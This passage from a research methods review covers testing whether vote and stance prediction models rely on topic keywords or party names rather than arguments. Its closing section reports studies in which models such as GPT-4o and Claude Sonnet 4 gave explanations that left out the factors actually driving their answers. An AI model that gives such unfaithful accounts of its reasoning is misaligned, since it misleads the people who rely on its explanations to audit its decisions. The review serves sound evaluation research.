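from past votes. For example, if Conservatives in the training data mostly voted against Labour motions, it predicts that the next Conservative will too. The study compares this model with MPNet, a relative of BERT that the researchers trained on the speeches, and with GPT-4o, which they used zero-shot.

| Information and model | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, split by date |
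|---|---|---|
| Parties only | 80% | 73% |
| Motion and speech, MPNet | 75% | 64% |
| Motion, speech and parties, MPNet | 86% | 76% |
| Motion and speech, GPT-4o | 66% | 66% |
| Motion, speech and parties, GPT-4o | 71% | 71% |

The split by date is the fairer test for the trained models because it prevents leaks between speeches on the same motion. On that split, the two party names predicted the vote nine points better than MPNet did from the text, and adding the text to the party names gained only three points. GPT-4o improved when it was given the parties but still did worse than the rule that used only the parties.

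To test whether a model reads the argument, a researcher should therefore remove the party names first. Deleting the metadata fields may not be enough, because the text itself can reveal the speaker's party. British MPs call colleagues from their own party "my honourable friend", so anyone who refers to a Conservative that way is almost certainly a Conservative.

The European data show a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues added the speaker's political group to the prompt, Gemini's accuracy on ECR members rose from 76.13% to 86.94% with the same speeches. Kreutner and colleagues varied the description of each member in the prompt. With only the member's name, the smaller Llama's F1, averaged over the vote labels in proportion to their frequency, was 0.681, barely above the 0.666 from always predicting the most common vote. Adding the national party raised it to 0.722, and adding all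 their other information about the member raised it only to 0.728. They never removed the debate speeches from the prompt, so these figures don't show how well the party alone would predict votes.

### Keywords alone and texts without them

A keywords-only run for the invented climate speech would give the model the words "climate change, climate action" and ask for the speaker's position on the bill. If the model answers "for", the words may have suggested support, or "for" may be its default answer. To distinguish between these, the researcher should also try keywords from other subjects, such as "fishing quotas, fleet", and allow the answer "cannot tell". A model that answers "for" to the climate words and "cannot tell" to the fishing words probably associates climate with support.

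Even then, the model may treat the words differently when they are part of a speech. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), Balepur, Desai and Rudinger studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Given only the answer options of a multiple-choice question, these models sometimes worked out what the missing question probably was, which is more sophisticated than following a shortcut. A model given a list of keywords could similarly guess at the speech they came from. If the list includes "polluters" and "2045", it might even correctly infer that the speaker was complaining about a late deadline.

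Deleting the keywords from the full text is closer to normal use. The researcher counts how many opposing texts the model switches from "for" to "against" after the deletion, and how many it switches the other way. Deleting any words can damage sentences, so the researcher should also test a second version of each text, with the same number of other words deleted at random from the same parts of speech.

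Suppose there are 150 opposing speeches that contain keywords. Removing the keywords corrects 20 wrong "for" labels and introduces 4 new ones, a net improvement of 16. Removing other nouns instead corrects 7 and introduces 5, a net improvement of 2. The difference of 14 is a rough estimate of how many errors depend on the keywords.

Even if there were no difference, the keywords could still matter, because a speech about climate policy is still recognizable without the word "climate". It will probably mention emissions, warming or the Paris Agreement, and those words could trigger the prediction instead. The list of keywords therefore needs to cover the topic's common vocabulary. But a longer list also removes more of the argument, which makes the result harder to interpret.

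### What shuffled words can show

Shuffling keeps every word but destroys most of the grammar. A model that gives the same labels to shuffled speeches as to the originals may still use more than which words are present. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) point out in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* that the remaining words often reveal the original order.

They trained a model to put shuffled sentences back in order. It restored about 95% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one order makes sense, but only about 51% of sentences like "Sam beats John", where either person could be the winner. They then shuffled texts that RoBERTa had labelled correctly and checked how often it gave the shuffled version the same label. RoBERTa tended to be more consistent when the original order was easier to recover, although the estimate was imprecise.

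The effect of shuffling also depended on the task. RoBERTa's sentiment labels for film reviews hardly ever changed, while on one inference task its consistency fell to near chance when the original word order was hard to recover. Stance probably falls in between. The words of "I cannot support it" have only one sensible order, so a model could still recognize the opposition after shuffling. But "I support the amendment, not the bill" and "I support the bill, not the amendment" contain the same words and take opposite sides on the bill. A shuffling test is most useful on speeches like these, and human readers can help find them. If people can still tell the speaker's position from the shuffled version, the model's success isn't evidence of a shortcut.

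Newer language models register word order. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly different models represent the same sentences internally. The similarity was 0.47 when both models received the original sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases, and 0.22 when one received shuffled sentences. Shuffling made little difference in the models' first layer, so the sensitivity to order develops in later layers. These results concern internal representations, not labels, so a model can represent word order and still choose its label based on the word "climate".

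### Comparing errors on opposing texts

The error-sorting test needs only the predictions that the researcher already has. It asks whether the model wrongly outputs "For" more often on counter-evidence texts than on other Against texts. This invented example has as many speeches on each side as EuroParlVote's test set, 774:

| | With keywords | Without keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Against texts that the model labels "For" | 42 of 150 (28%) | 75 of 624 (12%) |
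| For texts that the model labels "Against" | 21 of 350 (6%) | 64 of 424 (15%) |
| Accuracy on all texts | 437 of 500 (87.4%) | 909 of 1,048 (86.7%) |

The model is more than twice as likely to misclassify an Against text when the keywords are present, yet its overall accuracy is about 87% with or without them. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect the effect because 70% of the texts with keywords are For texts, where a push toward "For" helps. Among the texts with keywords, the model misclassifies about 24 more Against texts and about 32 fewer For texts than it would at the error rates for texts without keywords.

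A two-proportion *z*-test measures whether chance could easily explain the gap between 28% and 12%. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of texts, and *p* the rate for both groups together:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

Here *p* is 117/774, or 15.1%. The denominator is about 0.0326, so *z* is 0.160/0.0326, or about 4.9. If the true rates were equal, a *z* this high would occur in fewer than one in a million samples.

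Keywords may explain only a minority of the errors even when *z* is large. At the 12% rate, the model would have made about 18 errors on the counter-evidence texts instead of 42. The extra 24 are about a fifth of its 117 wrong "For" predictions and an eighth of all its errors.

If speeches with the keywords were simply harder to understand, the model should make more errors on both sides. In the example, it makes fewer errors on For texts when the keywords are present (6% compared with 15%), which fits a push toward "For" much better than it fits general difficulty. There could still be other causes, such as supporters speaking more clearly in climate debates than elsewhere.

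The *z*-test also assumes that the speeches are independent, which they aren't when several members speak about the same motion. If the model misunderstands a motion, it may get all of those speeches wrong for the same reason. A common correction divides *z* by

√[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *m* is the average number of speeches per debate and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same debate. With five speeches per debate and a correlation of 0.1, the 4.9 falls to about 4.1. When debates vary a lot in size, it is safer to resample whole debates many times and see how much the gap varies.

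Ravuru and Srivastava use this kind of comparison as a screening stage in UNMASK. For each suspicious pattern and the label it suggests, they take the texts that contain the pattern but have a different true label, and measure how often the model predicts the suggested label. They compare this rate with the rate on texts without the pattern and keep the pattern if a one-sided *z*-test gives a *p*-value below 0.01.

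Too many patterns pass the screen for it to serve as proof. All ten patterns tested on natural language inference passed, but editing the patterns out of the texts confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. On film reviews, eight patterns passed and the edits confirmed none.

### Choosing keywords without fitting them to the errors

A researcher who notices that many of the model's wrong "For" predictions mention climate, and then tests "climate" on the same speeches, will almost certainly find a gap, because the word was chosen for being common in those errors. The same thing happens when a program tries many words and keeps the best one. Even if none of 100 independent words had any effect, the largest of their *z* values would be about 2.5 on average, which would look convincing for a word chosen in advance.

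UNMASK avoids this problem by choosing patterns before it looks at the predictions of the model under test:

1. GPT-4o reads training texts in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. On natural language inference, this produced 625 candidates.
2. The program repairs or discards faulty code and merges duplicates, which left 172 candidates.
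3. It sets aside 30% of the labelled texts. On the rest, it counts how often each pattern occurs with and without each label, and applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of an association at least this strong if the pattern and the label were unrelated. It also corrects for the number of tests.
4. It repeats the test on the texts it set aside and keeps a pattern only if the association is still significant there.
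5. It removes patterns that are too common or predict the label poorly, groups those that tend to occur together, and keeps the ten best.

In steps 3 and 4, the odds ratio must also be at least 1.5. In the invented example, the odds of "For" are 350 to 150 with the keywords and 424 to 624 without them. The odds ratio is therefore (350/150) / (424/624), or about 3.4, well above the minimum. A researcher using EuroParlVote could choose keywords on the training set, confirm them on the development set, and save the test set for comparing errors.

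Statistical association doesn't distinguish topic keywords from words that express a stance. On film reviews, UNMASK's final list included "terrible" and "excellent", which a sentiment model should use. On online comments labelled for toxicity, Ravuru and Srivastava also tried ranking single words by their association with the label. The top ten were all insults, with no names for groups of people, whereas UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight group identities in the dataset. For stance, someone has to remove words like "reject" and "oppose" from the list by hand.

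The code that detects the keywords also needs checking. A search for the letters "rights" will find "copyrights", which would put debates about music licensing among the human rights speeches. Matching whole words prevents this in English, but in German a whole-word search for "Klima" would miss "Klimapolitik" (climate policy). Since EuroParlVote has speeches in 24 languages, a list of English keywords would put most climate speeches in the group without keywords and make the gap look smaller than it is.

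UNMASK's method fits supervised classifiers better than instructed models. A zero-shot model may react to a word that isn't associated with the votes in this collection, and Fisher's test would remove that word. For such a model, it is better to list the keywords of a few topics in advance, whether or not they predict the votes. One can also look for suspicious words in the model's errors on half of the debates and test those words on the other half.

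### Separating keywords from political groups

Suppose two political groups are hard to predict and also talk about climate more than others do. Their speeches would then make up a large share of the counter-evidence texts and raise the error rate there, even if the word "climate" had no effect. The totals from the worked example could have arisen this way:

| Against texts that the model labels "For" | With keywords | Without keywords |
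|---|---|---|
| Two hard-to-predict groups | 36 of 90 (40%) | 17 of 42 (40%) |
| All other groups | 6 of 60 (10%) | 58 of 582 (10%) |
| Total | 42 of 150 (28%) | 75 of 624 (12%) |

Within each row of groups, the keywords make no difference. The whole gap in the total arises because the two hard groups gave 60% of the opposing speeches with keywords but only 7% of those without. The same could realistically happen in EuroParlVote, where GPT-4o did worst on the Greens, who probably mention climate more than most groups.

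The Mantel-Haenszel test adjusts for this. For each group of speakers, it calculates how many of the wrong "For" labels would fall on texts with keywords if the keywords had no effect. The hard groups have 53 wrong labels in total, and 90 of their 132 speeches contain keywords, so the expected number is 53 × 90/132, or about 36.1. For the other groups, it is 64 × 60/642, or about 6.0. The sum is 42.1, and the model produced 42. The adjusted *z* is close to zero, compared with 4.9 before the adjustment.

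If the adjusted gap remained large, political group would be a much less likely explanation. The researcher could then repeat the test for other differences between the texts, such as length, since a long speech has more chances to contain a keyword and may be harder to label. The language of the speech and the type of motion matter for similar reasons. Splitting the texts by all of these at once leaves very few in each subset, so it is usually better to adjust for one or two at a time, or to fit a regression that includes them all.

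### How many texts the comparison needs

The number of texts needed depends mostly on how large a gap the researcher wants to detect. The figures below give an 80% chance of detecting the gap, assuming that the model wrongly outputs "For" on 12% of Against texts without keywords, that there are four such texts for every counter-evidence text, and that the researcher uses Ravuru and Srivastava's threshold of 0.01.

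| Wrong "For" rate on counter-evidence texts | Counter-evidence texts needed | Other Against texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | about 90 | about 360 |
| 20% | about 290 | about 1,160 |
| 16% | about 1,010 | about 4,040 |

They come from the approximation

*n*₁ = (2.33 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/4] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 2.33 corresponds to the threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Halving the gap from 16 points to 8 roughly triples the number of texts, and halving it again more than triples it. If speeches in the same debate tend to share errors, as in the correction above, all the numbers rise by another 40%.

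EuroParlVote's test set has only 774 Against speeches, which is enough to detect a gap of 16 points but not one of 8. A zero-shot model needs no training speeches, so the researcher can test it on all three parts of the dataset, which contain 3,841 Against speeches. If about a fifth of them include the keywords, the test could detect a gap of 5 or 6 points.

Testing a single political group is much harder. The Greens gave only 140 of the speeches in the test set, For and Against combined, so the set probably contains too few Against speeches by Greens to detect even a 16-point gap. A researcher would have to collect the group's Against speeches from the whole dataset, including some on subjects other than climate for comparison.

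## Testing by rewriting the stance or the vocabulary

Sorting a model's errors by whether the speech contains a keyword can't prove that the model relies on that keyword. Speeches with the keyword and speeches without it come from different people making different arguments, and a researcher can adjust only for measured differences.

Paired rewriting avoids this problem by comparing a speech with an altered version. A stance-flipped rewrite takes the opposite position in much the same vocabulary, so a model that uses the argument should change its answer. A keyword-swapped rewrite keeps the position but removes or replaces the topic keywords, so the answer should stay the same. Wang and Song used the same logic in their audit of memory shortcuts, where they gave otherwise identical texts famous and invented names.

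### Writing and checking the versions

The full design has four versions of each speech, one for every combination of stance and vocabulary. Here are the four for the invented climate speech, with the original at the top left:

| | Against the bill | For the bill |
|---|---|---|
| With keywords | Climate change is the gravest danger our children will face, and I have asked for climate action in this chamber for ten years. I thank the committee for its hard work. But this bill pays the largest polluters to carry on until 2045 and takes away cities' power to set stricter rules. We would be better off without it, and I cannot support it. | Climate change is the gravest danger our children will face, and I have asked for climate action in this chamber for ten years. I thank the committee for its hard work. This bill no longer pays the largest polluters to carry on until 2045 and gives back cities'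 power to set stricter rules. We would be worse off without it, and I support it. |
| Without keywords | This is the gravest danger our children will face, and I have asked for action in this chamber for ten years. I thank the committee for its hard work. But this bill pays the largest offenders to carry on until 2045 and takes away cities' power to set stricter rules. We would be better off without it, and I cannot support it. | This is the gravest danger our children will face, and I have asked for action in this chamber for ten years. I thank the committee for its hard work. This bill no longer pays the largest offenders to carry on until 2045 and gives back cities' power to set stricter rules. We would be worse off without it, and I support it. |

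The versions without keywords replace "polluters" as well as "climate", because "polluters" would reveal the topic. Replacing "climate change" with "global warming" would test whether the model reacts to a particular word, while the versions in the table test whether it reacts to the topic. The instructions should refer only to "the bill", because naming the "Climate Protection Bill" would put the keyword back into every version.

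The starting speeches should come from both supporters and opponents, with some speakers in each group who use the keywords and some who don't. Otherwise, all the real speeches end up in one cell of the table and all the artificial ones in the other three, and the model may just be reacting to artificial prose.

People who didn't write the versions then label the stance of each one, without knowing which stance the writer intended. Each reader should see only one version of a given speech, since two side by side would reveal what had changed. It also helps to ask readers of the keyword-free versions what the speech is about. If most answer "climate", the topic is still recognizable.

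When readers don't find the intended stance, the researcher should repair the version or drop all four, and report how often this happened. The researcher should also check whether the edit changed anything else. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a language model edited papers to make their reasoning unsound. Human checkers found that 90.2% of the edits did so, but only 79.4% were minimal.

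Finally, the model labels every version under the same instructions, each in a separate session so that it can't compare them.

### Comparing the answers

Suppose that a researcher does this for 100 speeches, which gives 400 texts. The table shows how many of the 100 versions in each cell the model labels "For":

| | With keywords | Without keywords | Keyword effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions for the bill | 96 | 90 | 6 points |
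| Versions against the bill | 30 | 10 | 20 points |
| Stance effect | 66 points | 80 points | |

The average stance effect is 73 points and the average keyword effect is 13, so this model depends much more on what the speaker argues than on the topic words. But the average keyword effect understates the problem in opposing speeches, where the keywords triple the number of errors from 10 to 30. In supportive speeches, the keywords push the model toward the right answer, but 90 are already correct, so there is little left to improve. For finding opponents of climate bills, the 20-point effect in opposing speeches is more relevant than the average.

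The 10 errors that remain without keywords need another explanation, such as a default to "For".

To judge whether chance could explain the 20 points, the researcher looks at individual pairs. Among the 100 opposing speeches, the model labels 8 "For" in both versions and 68 "Against" in both. Another 22 change from "For" to "Against" when the keywords go, and 2 change the other way. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that change:

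(22 − 2)² / (22 + 2) = 400/24 = 16.7.

If the keywords had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a value this high would occur less than once in 20,000 experiments.

Pairing also reduces the number of speeches needed. To detect an 8-point gap by sorting errors, a researcher needed about 290 counter-evidence texts and 1,160 other Against texts. If removing the keywords changes the prediction from "For" to "Against" for 10% of opposing speeches and the other way for 2%, about 190 opposing speeches, each in two versions, give the same 80% chance of detecting the effect at the same threshold. However, the researcher has to write and check the rewrites.

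### Where the method comes from

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) used a paired test to overturn an impressive result. In the task, a program receives a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements connects them. For example, one claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all of them do.

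BERT chose correctly 77% of the time in its best run, only three points below people with no training in the task. But Niven and Kao noticed that the word "not" was a clue to the answer. It appeared in just one of the two statements in 64% of the items, and that statement was the correct choice in 61% of those cases. BERT scored as high as 71% when they gave it only the two statements, without the claim or the reason.

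They then added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which made the other statement the correct one. If Google *is* a harmful monopoly even though people can choose not to use it, the connecting statement must be that all other search engines redirect to Google. Any rule based only on the two statements now gets exactly one item of each pair right, for a score of 50%. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%.

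*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the task, reports that small neural networks did no better than guessing once the data included opposing claims, probably because the claims were worded so similarly. BERT and those networks are far weaker than current models, so their failures are poor evidence about how a model in 2026 would do.

The design is still useful for stance, because it reverses the correct answer without changing the speech. A researcher can ask whether the climate speaker supports the bill, and then whether they support a motion to reject it. A change in the answer can't come from a difference in the speech's vocabulary. If the answer stays the same, though, the model may have misinterpreted the motion rather than followed a keyword.

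*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general recommendation. A contrast set is a group of small edits to one test item, most of which change its correct label. Experts write the edits without looking at any model's answers, to avoid tailoring the edits to one model's weaknesses. The main measure is consistency, the percentage of sets in which the model gets every version right, including the original.

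One of their ten datasets, PERSPECTRUM, is about stance. It includes the argument that school uniforms emphasize the social divisions they are supposed to remove, which counts against requiring uniforms but in favor of banning them. RoBERTa's accuracy was 85.7% on 217 edited items, compared with 90.3% on the original test, and it was right on both versions in 78.8% of pairs. People scored 91.5% on original items and 90.3% on edited ones, so the edits barely made the task more difficult for people.

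A model that responded only to the topic of school uniforms would have given the same answer to both claims and got one wrong. RoBERTa evidently did better on most pairs. But Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can only show that a model fails, because nobody can write every possible variation. A model that passes a test with climate keywords could still fail on "human rights".

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had paid workers reverse the sentiment of film reviews. The workers had to make the new label fit, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews was right on 79.3% of original test reviews but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, while BERT's accuracy fell less. (Researchers also train models on such rewrites, which is the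 "augmented" in the title.)

Newer models can fail on reversed statements too. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, had four small models rate their agreement with 239 policy statements. They then reversed statements, for example by adding "not", or changed only the grammar. They counted an error when a model clearly agreed or clearly disagreed with both a statement and its opposite, or switched sides after a purely grammatical change. The error rate ranged from 3.5% to 27.0% for Google's Gemma-3-4B and from 0% to 14.3% for the larger Qwen3-14B, depending on the kind of rewrite.

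These rates concern the models' own opinions, so they don't show how often the same models would misread someone else's opinion. They also exclude every pair in which either answer was close to neutral or too variable. Qwen3-14B gave a clear answer to only 40% to 56% of the statements, depending on the rewrite.

### Reversed speeches in the simulated European Parliament

The simulation by Kreutner and colleagues is the closest study to a stance-flip test on real parliamentary debates. Models given no description of a member to imitate voted For almost every time. Most of the speeches in the prompt were supportive, so the researchers wanted to know whether the speeches caused this.

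They had Llama3-70B identify the stance of each speech and write a new one taking the opposite stance, using only the arguments and information in the original. Three volunteers then judged one randomly chosen rewrite for each proposal. By majority vote, 43 of the 47 rewrites had the intended stance, and the volunteers agreed well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). With a sample this small, the true failure rate could be from about 3% to 20%.

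These are the numbers of proposals, out of 47, that each model voted for without a member's description:

| Model | Original speeches | Reversed speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 43 | 32 |
| Llama3-8B | 46 | 38 |
| Qwen-72B | 43 | 43 |
| Qwen-7B | 39 | 39 |

The speeches clearly affected the Llama models. But Llama3-70B still voted for 68% of the proposals, even though the reversal should have lowered the share of supportive speeches from about 67% to about 35%. The Qwen models' votes did not change.

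The Qwen models' votes don't establish that the models reacted to the topic and ignored the arguments. Topic words could have influenced the votes, since the reversed speeches kept much of the original vocabulary and the prompt still gave the proposal's title, such as "Nature restoration". But the models had to cast a vote, not label the speeches. A model could correctly identify that most speakers opposed a proposal and still vote for it, either because of a bias toward the proposal or because it voted For by default. Asking the Qwen models to label each reversed speech would have shown whether they could identify its stance. To test whether topic words affected the votes, those words could have been replaced in the titles and speeches.

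An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret when the model is imitating a particular member. In a stance test, the correct label changes with the speech, so a model that gives both versions the same label must be wrong about one of them. In the simulation, the correct answer is how the real member voted, which rewriting the speeches can't change. A model that has learned that a Social Democrat nearly always votes for social legislation should still predict "For".

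Kreutner and colleagues gave Llama3-70B the reversed speeches with descriptions of the members, without asking it to reason before voting. Its weighted F1 was 0.753, compared with 0.772 for the same setup with the original speeches. (Their best score, 0.793, came from runs with reasoning.) Always predicting the most common vote scores 0.666. Reversing the speeches therefore lowered the score only slightly, probably because the member's party and group already reveal a lot about the vote and the reversed speeches still describe the proposal.

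The overall drop was small, but predictions for some groups changed more. Predictions for Social Democrats, Greens and Renew members stayed mostly the same, while those for the Left, ECR and ID shifted toward "Against". Kreutner and colleagues suggest that Llama has trouble maintaining the views of members who differ from its default position. When they repeated the test on Llama3-8B, some predictions for ECR and ID members moved from "Against" to "For", although most of the speeches had become more negative. This is possibly because reversing the debate also turned those groups' critical speeches into supportive ones, and the model may have matched members to the arguments typical of their group.

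The results by subject are only weak evidence of keyword effects. Llama3-70B kept predicting "For" for left-wing members on proposals from the committees on employment and on women's rights, even though most of the reversed speeches advised against them. However, the dataset has only one proposal from the employment committee, on exposure limits for lead and other chemicals, and three from the women's rights committee. Left-wing parties also tend to support such measures, so the model may have relied on the member's party rather than the topic words.

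The two rewrites that Kreutner and colleagues print have other problems. One speech welcomes a law on the right to repair products. The reversed version is shorter and argues that small businesses would struggle to comply, a point the original never mentions. The other speech supports the EU's AI Act and prefers quality standards to a stricter "high-risk" category for some systems. Its reversed version calls for the stricter category and for caution, but never opposes the Act. A reader could take it as support for a tougher law, so a model that answered "For" would not necessarily be wrong.

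### UNMASK's edit test

In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava first screen for patterns linked to higher error rates, then use keyword-swapped rewrites. GPT-4o edits a text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A line of code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label by assigning its own without seeing the original. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

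They then measure how the edit shifts the probability that the classifier gives to the label the pattern suggests:

Δ*p* = *p*(label given the edited text) − *p*(label given the original text).

This measure is more sensitive than counting changed labels. If removing a pattern lowers the probability from 95% to 70%, the label stays the same, but Δ*p* is −25 points. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as confirmed if the average drop is more than 3 points and a paired *t*-test gives a *p*-value below 0.01.

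On natural language inference, the edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and these were the same in each of three training runs. The largest average drop, 15 points, came from removing words that the two sentences shared, because the classifiers had learned to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. Three patterns that affected BERT moved RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points on average. Two classifiers trained on the same data can therefore rely on different words, so a researcher has to test the model that will do the labelling.

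The tenth pattern combined words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. It had the strongest statistical link to its label, but the edits didn't confirm that either classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava think the classifiers probably don't. But they had only 27 usable pairs, too few to rule it out, and removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as the 7.9 points for one of the confirmed patterns.

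On two datasets of film reviews, where the patterns were words such as "terrible", the edits confirmed none of the patterns, and the average shifts were below 1 point. BERT may still rely on "terrible", because an edited review had to remain negative, so GPT-4o had to express the same opinion in other words that BERT could also use. Similarly, removing "reject" from a speech while keeping the speaker opposed to the bill should change the prediction little, whereas removing "climate" will change it if the model relies on that word. The edit test can therefore separate topic keywords from stance words, which the statistical ranking of words could not do.

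A human reviewer read 100 edits that had passed the automatic checks. The correct label was unchanged in 94: 45 of the 50 from natural language inference and 49 of the 50 from online comments. The five inference failures were borderline, such as softening "never" to "rarely".

Even a small share of bad edits can matter when the effects are small. Suppose 10% of the edits change the correct label, and a classifier that understands the texts perfectly lowers its probability by 80 points on those edits and by nothing on the rest. The average drop is 8 points, about the same as the 7.9 points for the confirmed pattern. The actual bad edits were subtle and probably caused smaller shifts, but a researcher should still repeat the analysis using only edits that people have checked.

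The checking code also has gaps. In the example that Ravuru and Srivastava print, GPT-4o rewrites a sentence about temples in Nepal to remove the negation, but it replaces "neither", "nor" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The result still has a negation, and the instructions had ruled out near-synonyms. The code accepts it because its list of negations includes "can't" but not "cannot".

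UNMASK can test a particular word like "climate" because code can detect it. But Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that topic shortcuts can't be written as rules that code can check. To test the topic, a researcher therefore needs people, or a carefully checked language model, to decide when an edit has removed it.

### How rewrites can mislead

Someone reversing a speech's stance will be tempted to add "I strongly oppose this bill". This gives the model an easy clue that real speakers often don't provide, and the keyword effect can disappear. In the word-counting classifier, removing "climate" from the original speech lowered the sum from 1.4 to −1.6, which changed the label. If "strongly oppose" has a weight of −3, adding it lowers the sum to −1.6 with "climate" still in the speech. Removing "climate" then lowers the probability of support from 17% to 1%, but the label is "against" both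 times, so a test that compares only labels misses the effect even though the classifier relies on "climate" exactly as much as before.

The film reviews that workers rewrote for Kaushik and colleagues suggest that people do add such clues. The workers changed "fascinating" to "expected", put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic, and raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. A small network trained on rewritten reviews correctly classified 89.1% of other rewritten reviews, while the same network trained on originals correctly classified 79.3% of originals. The rewritten reviews were apparently easier to classify, perhaps because their wording was blunter or more uniform.

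Results can also depend on who does the rewriting. When two workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 25%, and by even less in long reviews. Using several writers makes it less likely that one person's habits determine the result. Readers can also rate how openly each version states its position, so that researchers can compare equally explicit versions.

Using a language model to write the versions is cheaper but adds another risk. If the model associates climate vocabulary with support, it may drop that vocabulary when it writes an opposing speech. The opposing versions would then have too few keywords to reveal the error. This is more likely to go unnoticed when the model being tested also wrote the versions, as Llama3-70B did in the simulated parliament. Counting the keywords in every version will catch the simplest cases. Using a different model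 to write the versions also helps, but models from different companies may share the association, so people still need to check the stance.

Almost any rewrite changes something besides its target. Huang and colleagues found that changing only the grammar, such as from active to passive, typically moved Gemma-3-4B's answers by 0.6 to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points when they asked the same question again. A keyword test therefore needs control rewrites that rephrase the speech but keep both its stance and its keywords. If these change nearly as many labels as removing the keywords does, the model is mostly sensitive to wording in general.

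Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) offer a way to correct for such side effects in *RATE*. They studied reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, and used GPT-4o to change the sentiment of texts. GPT-4o also corrected typing errors, whichever way it changed the sentiment, so comparing originals with rewrites mixed the effect of sentiment with the effect of tidier text. When GPT-4o rewrote the texts again to restore the original sentiment, the scores did not return to their original values.

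They compare the first rewrite with the second, since both contain the side effects of rewriting. Suppose a model gives an original climate speech a 62% probability of "for". A rewrite without the keywords gets 40%, and a second rewrite that puts them back gets 52%. The original and the first rewrite differ by 22 points, but the two rewrites differ by only 12, so the keywords account for 12 points and the rewriting itself for the other 10.

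The correction works if the side effects are the same in both directions and add the same amount to the score whether or not the keywords are present. Stance rewrites could easily break the first condition. If the writing model makes speeches more polite when it turns support into opposition, but not when it turns opposition into support, the difference in politeness will remain in the comparison and look like part of the stance effect.

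## What the model's stated reasons and internal signals can show

The claim that topic words mislead models about votes rests largely on the models' own explanations. Lin and colleagues identified keyword mistakes by reading the reasons models gave for their wrong predictions. Reading these reasons, scoring each word's influence, and examining a model's internal states are all much quicker than rewriting speeches. These methods can suggest which words to test, but they can't establish that a word changed the prediction.

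### How a stated reason can be wrong

A model explaining its answer can cite something that had no effect on it, or leave out something that did. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o did both. One question described two volunteers at a bake sale, a low-income man who asked for help with measurements and a rich man who checked the oven, and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined". Its explanations always cited what the men were doing and never their wealth.

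Matton and colleagues then changed or removed one detail at a time and sampled 50 answers to each version. They measured how much the distribution of answers changed, where zero means no change. The score was 0.03 for the men's tasks and 0.64 for their wealth. When they removed the wealth detail, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help.

The same could happen with votes. Suppose a model outputs "For" by default on an unclear climate speech and then explains that the speaker "supports climate action". A reader would count this as a keyword mistake, although the word "climate" had no effect on the output. Another model might react to "climate" but explain that the speaker "wants a stronger version of the bill". A reader would count that as misread criticism, another of Lin and colleagues' error types.

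Any summary of a climate speech will contain the word "climate", so finding the word in a model's explanation doesn't show that the model has acknowledged relying on it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, count a factor as cited only if the model discusses its role in the decision, not if it just repeats the input. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it called a debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern for one applicant but said that good credit outweighed the same ratio for the other.

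Another problem is that Lin and colleagues sorted only wrong predictions. If 60% of the explanations for wrong "For" predictions cite climate, this suggests a keyword problem only if the figure is lower for comparable speeches that the model labelled correctly. They also don't report rerunning the model with words in the speech changed, although their website can rerun it with changed information about the speaker.

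### Experiments that plant a cue

Researchers can measure how often a model's explanation leaves out a real influence by adding a known influence to the prompt. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. They added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when cues changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

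Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which are models whose learned numbers are published by their developers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a cue and once with each of six cues. For each question, all six cues pointed to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer with a cue, Young counted the cue as influential and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it.

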